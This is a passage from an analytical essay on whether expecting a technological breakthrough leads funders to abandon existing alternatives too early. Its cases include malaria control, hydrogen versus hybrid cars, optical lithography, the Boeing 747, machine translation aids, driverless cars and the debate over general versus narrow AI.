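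Jeffery estimated that 18 countries receiving American help spent about $790m on malaria eradication between 1956 and 1969, about $450m of it from the United States. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it instead. By then, less money was available for control. UNICEF and other agencies moved their support to general health programmes, and *The Global Health System* puts foreign aid for malaria control at less than $20m a year between 1975 and 1994. American aid to Jeffery's 18 countries alone had averaged $32m a year, before allowing for inflation.

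Malaria returned in many places. India had about 100,000 cases in 1965 and 6 million in 1976. Sri Lanka, which had nearly eliminated malaria, reported more than 1.5 million cases between 1968 and 1970. Its surveillance system had failed to react to four years of worsening figures, although malariologists had known for decades that epidemics there came in cycles.

Malaria often resurged after cuts to the spraying itself, so the resurgence is not good evidence that dropping the older methods was a mistake. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, link India's epidemic to a shortage of DDT after American aid ended. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. The literature attributed 68 of them at least partly to weaker control programmes and linked only 24 to resistance to insecticides or drugs. These attributions are often weak, since only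 45 of the 273 suggested causes rested on detailed analysis.

The malaria campaign also protected millions of people, and by 1975 WHO had certified 21 countries or territories as free of the disease. Jeffery pointed out that most were islands or places where malaria was already declining. The later smallpox campaign is stronger evidence that abandoning research was a mistake. Its organisers learned from malaria, let countries adapt the plan and treated continuing research as essential. Smallpox is a very different disease, but their success shows that an eradication campaign does not have to give up research.

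### Hybrid cars and hydrogen

The Clinton administration and the American carmakers ran a research programme called the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. According to DieselNet, it aimed for an affordable family car by 2004 that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel. To reach that figure, the carmakers relied mainly on hybrids, which combine an engine with an electric motor and a battery. GAO's *Research and Development* (2002) puts the cost of the partnership at $1.2bn.

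In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles with FreedomCAR, a programme centred on hydrogen fuel cells, which use a chemical reaction to produce the electricity that drives the car. The partnership's research funding was redirected to the new programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003). The transport researcher Daniel Sperling described this as a shift "away from technologies close at hand" towards one that was further off but promised much larger oil savings. *Updating Automotive Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the plan had merit but that the government would have to do more to get the cars onto the market.

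A year later President Bush announced $720m of new money for hydrogen research. He suggested that a child born that day, who would reach driving age in about 2019, might have a hydrogen car as a first car. According to the National Academies, the administration promised to request $1.7bn for the whole effort between 2004 and 2008, and Congress provided about $310m for 2005. The earlier partnership never had new government money, because agencies had to fund it from their existing budgets. So although hydrogen took over the hybrid programme's funding, much of the government's spending on hydrogen was new money.

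California made a similar change. Since 1990 the state had required carmakers to sell a rising share of cars with no exhaust emissions, which at the time meant battery cars. In 2003 its Air Resources Board let the large carmakers meet part of the requirement by producing about 250 fuel-cell cars between them by 2008.

The federal government changed direction again in 2009. The new energy secretary, Steven Chu, doubted that hydrogen cars would be widely used within ten to twenty years and proposed cutting most of the money for them. Congress restored much of it, but the administration also gave $2.4bn in grants for batteries and electric vehicles.

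Another possible explanation for the earlier decisions is that carmakers wanted to put off selling battery cars at a loss, and the prospect of a distant hydrogen car let them do so. This fits California well, because General Motors and other companies had sued the state over its rules, and in 2002 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing them. The regulators may have accepted fuel cells largely to get a settlement. Opposition to the federal partnership also predated the FreedomCAR proposal. In 2000 the House of Representatives voted to end the partnership's funding, although Congress later reinstated it.

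Drivers also lost less from the cancellation than one might expect. Toyota had sold its Prius hybrid in Japan since 1997 and in the United States since 2000, and it kept selling the car. The American programme's 80-mile-per-gallon car existed only as prototypes. The public lost whatever improvements the cancelled research would have brought to the hybrids already on sale, and nobody knows how large those would have been. The programme is a weaker example of early defunding than malaria.

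### Chip-making and the limits of light

To make a chip, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects a pattern onto it through a template called a mask. This process is called optical lithography, and a chip can need up to twenty rounds of it. Smaller patterns make faster chips, so manufacturers care most about the finest detail the light can print.

In the late 1970s experts were confident that optical lithography would soon reach its limit. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs their reasoning from a standard formula in optics:

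smallest detail = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture is a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends on things such as the quality of the light-sensitive coating. Experts took k to be 1 and expected to use light with a wavelength no shorter than about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), so the lens was the only remaining variable.

A larger lens prints finer detail but has a shallower depth of focus, the range of distances at which the image stays sharp:

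depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

When k is 1, dividing the second formula by the first shows that the depth of focus equals the smallest detail times 0.5/(numerical aperture). Manufacturers wanted the depth of focus to be at least three times the smallest detail, because wafers are never perfectly flat or perfectly placed. The numerical aperture therefore could not exceed about 0.167, which limited the smallest detail to about 1.44 microns at a wavelength of 0.24 microns. Experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

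The formulas were correct, but most of the numbers in them changed.

| | Assumed in the late 1970s | Reached by the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | up to 0.5 |
| Depth of focus needed | 3 times the smallest detail | about equal to the smallest detail |
| k | 1.0 | 0.8 in factories, 0.5 in laboratories |
| Expected limit | 1.4 microns | about 0.2 microns |

Lenses improved partly because Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the market. The old figure of 0.167 also reflected the machines of the time, which used mirrors that were hard to enlarge. Chipmakers learned to position wafers more precisely, so they could tolerate a shallower depth of focus. Chemists developed better coatings. Henderson concludes that the industry had mistaken the performance of its current lenses, coatings and factories for a law of physics.

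IBM alone spent more than $1bn on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines needed to print details of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a machine had to print details of 0.1 microns to succeed. X-ray masks were also difficult to make because they had to be the same size as the pattern on the chip, whereas an optical mask could be five times as large because a lens shrank the image.

The experts Henderson consulted still expected chipmakers to stop using optical machines for the most advanced chips within three or four years, when the details to be printed reached a limit of about 0.2 microns. They were wrong too. Semiconductor Digest later described ways to print details of 0.07 microns using light with a wavelength of 0.193 microns. Chipmakers later adopted extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, for their most advanced chips, but they didn't use it for large volumes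 until about 2019.

Henderson also cites Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives, where such forecasts were self-fulfilling. Companies predicted the limits of a component and moved their money to a competing technology, so the component stopped improving. In lithography, companies invested in X-rays because of the forecasts, but Nikon, Canon and their competitors could still sell better optical machines every few years.

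### The 747 and the supersonic airliner

In the 1960s, many people in aviation expected passengers on long routes to move to supersonic aircraft. The journey from London to New York took about three hours on Concorde and eight to ten on an ordinary jet (World Economic Forum, *In its 50th year, this is the story of the Jumbo Jet*, 2018). Boeing was developing a supersonic airliner with government money. It was also designing the 747, a much larger subsonic jet, under the engineer Joe Sutter.

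Sutter recalled that colleagues thought his 747 team was working on "obsolete technology", according to University of Washington Magazine's *Joseph Sutter, ’43, is the ‘father’ of the Boeing 747*. His team had an old warehouse, while the supersonic team had brand-new offices. AirlineReporter quotes him as saying that Boeing's leaders told him to cut 1,000 engineers, and that his staff replied that they needed 800 more. The order to cut engineers may have had little to do with supersonic flight, since Boeing was at one point spending $5m a day on the 747.

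The airline Pan Am made the project possible. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *The Evolving 747*, Pan Am's head, Juan Trippe, signed a letter of intent with Boeing in December 1965 and ordered 25 aircraft for $525m the following April. One option was to enlarge Boeing's 707, but Pan Am knew that a far more powerful engine was in development, and Trippe did not want to buy an aircraft that would soon be surpassed by one designed around that engine. He was willing to wait a few years for the engine, but not to wait for supersonic flight.

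Sutter's team designed the 747 so that airlines could convert it to carry cargo if passengers left. The early sales forecast was only a "couple of hundred" aircraft. Planning for freight gave the 747 its wide cabin. In Smithsonian magazine's *The “Father of the 747”*, Sutter called the decision to make it a good freighter probably one of the most important, because it determined the size of the fuselage.

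Sutter said that a manufacturer does not begin to get its money back until at least five years after committing to a new airliner, which for the 747 meant 1971 at the earliest. The American supersonic airliner was officially due in mid-1974, so Boeing could count on only about three years of returns before the competition arrived. The 747's second use as a freighter mattered because the plane could go on selling in that role afterward.

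Pan Am received its first 747 in January 1970. By then Boeing had abandoned the movable wing of its planned supersonic aircraft, and Time's *Aircraft* reported that the change would delay that plane by at least two years. The government later stopped paying for the supersonic project. Concorde entered service in 1976, but most passengers still flew on ordinary jets. Boeing had built about 1,000 747s by the early 1990s, and production lasted 53 years, ending with a freighter.

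Building the 747 was riskier than Boeing's success makes it look. The Pan Am Historical Foundation notes that failure could have bankrupted both Boeing and Pan Am, and the early 747s rarely flew full. Joe Sutter, the plane's chief engineer, thought that anyone who studied the project the way companies do now would have decided it was not worth the effort.

### Do threatened technologies improve faster?

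Optical lithography improved greatly while X-ray lithography threatened to replace it, much as Rosenberg describes sailing ships improving after steam arrived. Scholars use the term "sailing-ship effect" for the claim that the makers of an old technology improve it faster because a new one threatens them. If this is true, a funder who cuts the old technology as soon as a successor appears gives it up just when it is about to get better.

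Henderson lists several examples that James Utterback and Linsu Kim collected. Icebox makers improved their products dramatically when electric refrigerators arrived, and steam locomotive builders did the same when diesel engines appeared. Better gas lamps nearly bankrupted Thomas Edison's young electric company.

In these examples, improvement followed a threat, but that does not show that the threat caused it. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that other scholars considered model examples and found the effect in neither. Even the original case, sail against steam, is disputed. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, note that the only earlier quantitative study of it had found no evidence for the effect, but their own statistical analysis did find it.

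Nobody can observe how quickly sailing ships would have improved without steam. Shipbuilders also competed with one another, and better materials would have helped them anyway. Similarly, Nikon and Canon were competing for customers with other makers of optical lithography machines, so they would have had good reason to build better lenses even if nobody had invented X-ray lithography. Henderson's account fits ordinary competition at least as well as it fits the sailing-ship effect.

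Engineers sometimes look for a replacement while the existing technology still works well and can still improve. *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly* (De Liso, 2026) discusses what Edward Constant, in his history of the jet engine, called a "presumptive anomaly": engineers conclude from basic science that the current technology will fail under future conditions, or that something else will do far better. Aircraft engineers of the 1930s used physics to predict the limits of the piston engine, and they were right to turn to jets. Lithography experts reasoned in much the same way forty years later and were wrong. A funder hearing such an argument can ask which of its numbers come from physics and which describe current equipment. The lithography argument combined formulas from physics with a lens value of 0.167 that described the equipment of the time.

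### Three explanations

Some alternatives may have survived because they had several independent funders. Malaria control depended heavily on a few funders. The United States supplied more than 85% of WHO's special account for eradication until it stopped contributing in 1963, and countries that wanted a different approach could not get international money for it. By contrast, the chip industry had many chipmakers and several manufacturers of optical machines, so IBM could spend $1bn on X-rays without taking anything from Nikon's budget. Hybrid cars survived the end of the American programme because Toyota did not depend on it.

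The 747 fits this explanation less well, since it relied at first on one manufacturer and one airline. But Boeing and Pan Am risked their own money on it, while the government sponsored the supersonic airliner, so nobody had to cancel one to pay for the other. Having a different funder from the breakthrough may therefore matter more than the number of funders.

The explanation that best fits the four cases is whether the alternative had paying customers. Chipmakers needed machines they could use that year, and Pan Am had ordered 25 aircraft. Drivers were already buying the Prius, but the American partnership's 80-mile-per-gallon car was not for sale. Malaria control programmes relied on governments and donors because most people at risk were too poor to pay for them.

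However, customers protect the products they buy, and they seldom buy research. Utilities kept ordering water-cooled reactors while the Atomic Energy Commission cut research into the safety of those reactors in favor of the breeder reactor. Malaria research was similarly unprotected, because a government could buy DDT without paying for research into why it might stop working. Customers can also leave, as the Delta rocket's did when NASA offered them cheap launches on the Shuttle.

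The third explanation is that fields kept alternatives that would still be useful if the breakthrough came. Only Boeing clearly planned for such a use, and some alternatives that had one were dropped anyway. Fuel-cell cars need electric motors and can use batteries, so research on hybrids would have remained useful if hydrogen had succeeded, but the government still cancelled the partnership. Optical machines could have kept printing the coarser layers of chips if X-rays had taken over the finest ones, but nothing in Henderson's account suggests that manufacturers kept improving them for this reason.

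Malaria shows how a field's decision to keep or drop alternatives can depend on what its funders expect. Legislators would not pay for further malaria research because it would have been of little use if eradication succeeded everywhere. The research would become essential if eradication failed, but funders who were sure of success had no reason to consider that possibility.

| Case | Funders independent of the breakthrough's sponsor | Paying customers | Second use |
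|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria control and research | few | few | mainly if eradication failed |
| American hybrid research | none for the programme, but Toyota had its own | none for the prototypes | yes, in fuel-cell cars |
| Optical lithography | many | many | probably, for coarser layers |
| Boeing 747 | Boeing and Pan Am | Pan Am, then other airlines | yes, as a freighter |

These four cases cannot settle which explanation is right. In chip-making and aviation, the customers were also the independent source of money, so both explanations predict that the older technology would survive. The two pairs also differ in that private companies made the decisions in chip-making and aviation, while public bodies made most of them for malaria and cars. Optical lithography and the 747 may simply have been better than their rivals, in which case they would have won even with fewer customers or less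 money.

### What hand-picked cases cannot show

These four hand-picked cases show that early defunding can happen and suggest how, but they do not show how often it happens. They are well known because the forecasts failed in memorable ways. When a funder drops an old technology and the new one arrives on time and satisfies everyone, few people write about what the funder gave up. The piston engine in airliners is one of the exceptions, because historians were interested in the jet.

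This bias can be large. Suppose funders in 100 fields drop an alternative because they expect a breakthrough, and they are right in 90. A historian looking for mistakes could fill a book with the other ten and never mention the 90. A historian looking for stubborn companies that turned out to be right, as Boeing did, would find them just as easily, and would miss the companies that went bankrupt improving something nobody wanted any more.

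To estimate how often fields drop their alternatives, a researcher would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. The researcher could, for example, take every technology that trade journals described in a given year as about to be replaced, then follow its budget, sales and supposed successor for thirty years. The study would also need a comparison group of technologies with no predicted successor, because budgets fall for many other reasons.

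Cohen and colleagues came closer to this for malaria than anyone has for early defunding. They searched five sets of databases for reports of resurgence in three languages, screened 927 records, read 393 in full and kept 208. Their 75 cases are therefore much less likely to reflect one historian's choice of examples. But they looked only for places where malaria came back, so their review cannot show how often a country weakened its control programme without malaria returning.

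## Did earlier hopes for full automation hold back tools that assist people?

Computer aids for translators had to compete with an expected breakthrough in machine translation from the start, whereas malaria control and optical lithography were already in use when people began to expect something better. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, recalled that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. He estimated that the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers by the end of 1958 and spent about $3m that year, half of it in the United States.

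Many of these researchers were working towards what Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher, called fully automatic, high quality translation. A computer would turn a Russian article into English as well as an experienced translator could, and nobody would have to correct the result.

Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His best-known example was a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. The sentence does not contain that information, and Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a computer all the general knowledge that translators use.

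Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to develop a partnership between a computer and a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's draft. He argued that agencies short of expert translators should not wait until the editor had almost nothing left to do. He complained that researchers had put so much effort into reducing the editor's share of the work that they had neglected practical questions, such as how to organise the computer's dictionary. An earlier version of his argument, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), partly blames the lack of machine-aided translation centres on researchers' reluctance to give up their "pet idea" of full automation.

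This is direct testimony that the hope of full automation held back a more modest tool, though it comes from a critic of that hope. Bar-Hillel's own survey describes other obstacles. No machine could yet read print reliably, so somebody had to type in the Russian text. That could cost half a cent a word, when human translators charged only one to three cents. Somebody also had to compile the dictionaries.

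### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the agencies paying for this research wanted advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) estimated that the government had spent $19.8m on machine translation research. The Defense Department had provided $11.9m, the National Science Foundation $6.6m and the CIA $1.3m. The committee found that no machine could produce a useful translation of general scientific text without human help, and it saw no immediate prospect of a machine that could.

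Translation with human help was also disappointing. The Air Force used a computer to translate Russian and a staff to edit the results. An average document took 109 days, and the work cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators. When ALPAC had 23 translators try both methods, editing the computer's output took about as long as translating. The four fastest translators all worked more slowly when editing, while 11 of the other 19 worked faster.

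Simpler aids did better. At a German military translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed a glossary of those terms in the order they appeared. In a test, four translators took 66% longer on average with ordinary dictionaries than with the glossary, which also reduced errors by a third. In Luxembourg, the European Coal and Steel Community used a computer to search a collection of sentences for those most like the one a translator was working on. Each new query added to the collection.

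ALPAC recommended that the government support work on such aids, better reference books and ways to speed up human translation. It also wanted computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, to be funded as a science. Its chairman, John Pierce, estimated that this research needed $2.5m to $3m a year, more than the government had been spending on machine translation. He gave this estimate because of a fear that the report, read on its own, would lead funders to abandon computational linguistics too.

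That is roughly what happened, according to Kay (1973), in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages*. He wrote that for almost ten years funders refused any project involving language and computers, "however modest or sound", and acted on none of ALPAC's positive recommendations. Kay, a computational linguist, had helped to design a translation system, so he had an interest in the matter, and he probably exaggerated. Nelson (1967) reported that a few American institutions, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA, still had machine translation projects. A history on the website of the translation company Pangeanic also describes the ALPAC report's impact as exaggerated in some respects.

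The Air Force kept its translation computer running until 1970, then replaced it with a newer system. Kay describes a small test in 1971 in which editors using the new system processed about 400 words an hour, compared with 450 for translators working without it. The kind of system that ALPAC had criticised most stayed in service, while researchers with more modest proposals struggled to get money.

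The loss from neglecting tools that assist translators is hard to estimate. The government spent about $13m a year on translation. If half of that paid for translators' time, and glossaries saved as much time everywhere as they did in Mannheim, they would have saved about $2.6m a year, before the cost of making them. Applying the Mannheim result everywhere is generous, because the test involved only four people. ALPAC also found that translators were plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month, so there was little need for tools that made them faster.

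Machine translation therefore does not fit the definition of early defunding well. Before 1966, translators' aids had little funding to lose, although the hope of full automation may have kept them from getting more. After 1966, funding for them suffered because funders had lost that hope. The aids and the full-automation projects both involved language and computers, and often the same researchers, so a funder who had lost faith in one could easily reject both. A modest project in the same field as an expected breakthrough can lose money both when expectations rise and when they collapse.

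### Kay's translator's assistant

In a report for the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, *The proper place of men and machines in language translation*, Kay (1980) proposed a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor with a few extra functions for translators, such as a dictionary. The machine would begin with tasks that had little to do with translation and gradually take over more of the work. Kay thought this could eventually lead to full machine translation, so he saw the modest tool as a route to the breakthrough.

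Green, Heer and Manning, in *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI*, list three benefits that Kay expected. The machine could point out uncertain passages while it had the translator's attention, the translator could correct a mistake before it caused others, and the machine could learn from the corrections. Kay's proposal had little effect on the commercial tools of the 1980s, perhaps because few people saw it before a journal published it in 1997.

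Lack of money was one difficulty, but some assistive tools also did not yet save people time. Researchers at Brigham Young University had been building an interactive system since the 1970s, and Green and colleagues report that it needed about 30 minutes of a person's time for a 250-word document. A human translator could produce a first draft in about the same time.

Bar-Hillel was right about the near future but wrong to rule out full automation altogether. Fifty-four years later, Green and colleagues found that Google Translate still failed on his sentence about the pen in many languages. General-purpose models can now translate it. By 2024 one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the best systems for most language pairs in the field's main annual comparison. In 2026 people read a great deal of unedited machine translation, and many professional translators spend much of their time correcting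 machine drafts.

Bar-Hillel's other warning has lasted better. Some groups in his day were willing to accept translations that read smoothly but were right only about 95% of the time. He thought this dangerous because a reader might not notice which sentences were wrong. He preferred a machine that showed the editor several possible translations when it could not determine the right one, even if the result was ugly.

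### Licklider's interval

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who worked on computers, expected machines to do most thinking eventually, but he wanted to build tools for people in the meantime. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) cites an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left about five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500".

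Licklider's reasoning resembles the earlier calculations for slow projects. At a 5% discount rate and an expected wait of twenty years for the breakthrough, a tool that takes five years to develop is worth about six times its yearly benefit, even if the breakthrough then makes it useless. Licklider had some evidence that the yearly benefit would be large. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample.

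In October 1962 Licklider became the first director of the computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office* gives his initial budget as $10m a year. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts all federal funding for computer science research in 1960 at less than $10m.

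Much of the money went on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once and get answers while they work. Kita reports in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003) that eight of the first nine organisations the office funded were working on something related to time-sharing. The office also paid for Douglas Engelbart's research on using computers to help people solve problems, which later produced the computer mouse. Its most famous project was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

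The same office paid for research on AI. Project MAC, a time-sharing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had $2.3m a year and spent about a third of it on AI, according to the National Research Council. ARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. Interactive tools and AI therefore grew together, with one main sponsor. This is a counterexample to the idea that people who expect a breakthrough neglect everything else.

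Licklider's circumstances were unusually good. He had a large new budget, so he could pay for tools without taking money from AI researchers, and he had not won it by promising that machines would soon make the tools unnecessary. He also had a lot of freedom. His office's purpose was to improve military command and control, and Kita points out that the 1961 study behind it never mentioned time-sharing. Not all of his choices helped people work with computers. He asked Engelbart to use a distant time-shared machine instead of the local computer Engelbart wanted, and Engelbart remembered his first year as very unproductive.

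Licklider favoured tools that help a person over "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed for full automation and given people whatever jobs the machine could not do. The people in such a system are there "more to help than to be helped". When ALPAC asked about post-edited machine translation, Licklider, by then at IBM, said he would not advise his company to offer it. By his distinction, the Air Force's editors were helping the machine, whereas the Mannheim glossary was a tool for translators.

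### Drivers who stopped watching

Google had the same problem with cars. In about 2012 it lent employees cars that could steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorways. The employees promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them. Some still used their phones or put on make-up. One turned round to search the back seat at 65 miles an hour, and another fell asleep. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, renamed Waymo, said in 2017 that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. Google gave up driver assistance and worked only on cars that would need no driver.

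Google dropped a partly automated driving product when driverless cars were still years away, but mainly because tests suggested that the product was unsafe. Expecting full automation probably made the decision easier, since a company with no hope of building a driverless car would have had more reason to look for ways to keep drivers alert.

A better system can make drivers less attentive, which cancels part of the improvement. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver, who has learned not to trust it, catches 99% of them. The driver misses one mistake every 10,000 miles. Engineers then make the car a hundred times more reliable, so it makes one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and catches half of them. The number of missed mistakes falls only by half, to one every 20,000 miles.

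Real systems seem to have this weakness. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, rated how well 14 partly automated systems kept drivers attentive. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable. The institute also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. By contrast, it found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the vehicle in front. Emergency braking leaves the driver in control and acts only when the driver fails to, so nobody has to supervise it.

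### Argo AI and the transit votes

Ford moved its money in the opposite direction from Google. In 2016 it promised a car with no steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and the next year it agreed to invest $1bn in Argo AI, a self-driving company. In October 2022 Ford wrote off $2.7bn on Argo, which closed, and moved spending to driver assistance. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself. In December 2024 General Motors similarly stopped funding the robotaxi service of its subsidiary Cruise, after spending more than $10bn.

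When their forecasts changed, these companies took money from the expected breakthrough and put some of it into a product they could already sell. But driverless cars were closer than Ford's decision suggested. Waymo provided about 14 million driverless trips in several American cities in 2025, and Baidu ran a large service in China. In 2024, American regulators began investigating BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, after cars using it hit stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes.

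The New York Times reported in July 2018 that opponents of large transit plans in Nashville, Indianapolis and Detroit had also argued that driverless cars would soon make buses and trains obsolete. In November 2016, about 59% of Indianapolis voters approved a tax for better buses. Voters in the Detroit region narrowly rejected a transit tax on the same day. In May 2018, about 64% of Nashville voters rejected a $5.4bn plan that included light rail.

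The votes do not show how many people the argument persuaded. Nashville's plan also needed higher taxes and had well-funded opponents, and the mayor who championed it had resigned two months before the vote. In November 2024, voters there approved a different plan, based mainly on buses and pavements, by about two to one. By then driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in other cities, so their arrival had not turned Nashville's voters against public transport.

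### Which car is easier to control?

Having a human driver ready to take over may not make a car more controllable. In a partly automated car, many errors come from the way the driver and the machine work together, and these are hard to find early because the manufacturer cannot easily observe millions of drivers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. Sending the software was cheap, but a few months later regulators opened an inquiry into whether it had solved the problem.

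A company that runs a driverless fleet owns the cars, records every trip and can take every car off the road. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later, and within days Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. But regulators still depended on the company for information, and Cruise at first failed to tell them clearly that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

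Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only the places where it chose to operate. Even so, they make it hard to argue that Google should have sold the motorway system while it waited. Tools like emergency braking and the Mannheim glossary were better candidates for funding in the meantime, because they left a person doing the work and did not depend on that person to catch the machine's rare mistakes.

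## Who says the pursuit of general AI takes resources from narrower systems?

Modest tools also have defenders in AI today. One is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and ran it until August 2026. Others are computer scientists, economists and physicists, and they do not all want the same tools.

Critics usually claim that money, people or computing power moved from narrow systems to general ones, that they moved because somebody expected general AI, and that the move was a mistake. Each claim can be true without the others. Aircraft engineers were right to leave piston engines for jets, and a company may move staff to a chatbot because the chatbot is selling. A critic can also show that general models are hard to test without showing that any project's budget shrank.

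### Hassabis and the slower path

In August 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". According to *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025), he said that leading laboratories had systems similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held them back because of flaws such as invented facts.

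In April 2026 Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, read the Guardian quotation back to him and asked what the world had gained and lost. His answer contains an argument:

1. General AI may be the most transformative technology in history, so scientists should build it slowly, in a collaboration like the physics laboratory CERN, and understand each step.
2. Narrow systems that use the same algorithms can deliver many of the benefits in the meantime.
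3. It would therefore have been better to take perhaps one or two decades longer over general AI, and to build many more systems like AlphaFold while waiting.

AlphaFold is good evidence for the second premise. Finding the structure of one protein by experiment could take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold could predict one in seconds, so DeepMind used it to predict the structures of about 200 million known proteins and put them in a free database. Hassabis told Abram that more than three million scientists use it, including people who study malaria and other neglected diseases and have little money for experiments.

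But there may not be many problems like protein folding. Biologists had already measured a large number of structures, so DeepMind had examples to train on and a clear way to score the results. A cure for cancer is much harder to score. Hassabis said that a drug takes about ten years to develop, that only about 10% of candidates get through clinical trials, and that knowing a protein's structure is a small part of the work. A decade of building more systems like AlphaFold would have helped drug researchers, but it might not have cured cancer.

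The two halves of his plan also depend on each other. In October 2026 Hassabis predicted general AI in two to three years, which corresponds to an arrival rate of about 40% a year. If the careful path had added fifteen years to the wait, the rate would have been a little under 6%. Assuming general AI made it worthless, the three-year, £30m project in the earlier examples would be worth £6m at the first rate and £68m at the second. So the case for narrow systems is strong if general AI arrives as slowly as Hassabis wanted, but if it arrives as soon as he expects, the case depends much more on whether those systems will still be useful afterwards.

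Hassabis also sees gains in the faster path. Progress is quicker, including on the good uses. The public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, so people can adjust to AI gradually. Millions of users also find faults that a company's own testers would miss. This matters for controllability because a narrow system in a laboratory may be easier to specify but have far fewer people looking for its mistakes.

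Hassabis mostly blames competition for the failure to take the slow path. Researchers had expected to need one, two or three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language, but existing methods turned out to be enough. After ChatGPT became popular, companies found themselves in a "ferocious" commercial race, alongside rivalry between the United States and China. He made the same complaint at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in June, warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

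The expectation of general AI explains only part of this shift. By the time Google reorganised its AI work around chatbots, a rival's chatbot had attracted a huge number of users, so Google was responding to a present threat. But investors who finance large losses need a reason to expect much larger profits later. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. The institute criticises these companies, but its account suggests that the expectation of general AI helped to fund the race even if it did not start it.

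### AGI as a goal for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues object more broadly to AGI as a goal in their 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They list six "traps" that make it harder for the field to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

They call one trap the "goal lottery". Researchers fall into it when incentives, circumstances or luck lead them to adopt a goal without enough scientific, engineering or social merit. For example, researchers chase top scores on popular tests because these bring money and reputation, even when the tests poorly predict how a system performs in use.

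"Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off important decisions. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. For example, a hospital might buy a general model without deciding which tasks it should do or how accurate it must be. The hospital would still have to make those decisions, perhaps after doctors had come to depend on the model.

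Only one of the six traps, "normalized exclusion", deals directly with resources. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the most advanced research needs computing power that very few people can get. Even top universities have a fraction of what many companies use. They think the gap is especially large when AGI is the goal, because current attempts rely on enormous scale and a few technology companies make most of them. The goal lottery concerns resources indirectly, since a badly chosen goal can attract money that a better one needed. Three others are about false agreement over what AGI means, bad science, and treating questions of value as purely technical.

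They argue that the field should divide its computing power more evenly among many specific goals. Their main reasons are that researchers disagree about what AGI is and why it would be worth having, and that groups solve problems better when their members try different approaches.

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from general research on how groups solve problems. The paper also does not measure how much computing power moved from narrow systems to general ones. A gap between companies and universities does not show such a shift, because a company can build narrow systems and a university can study general models.

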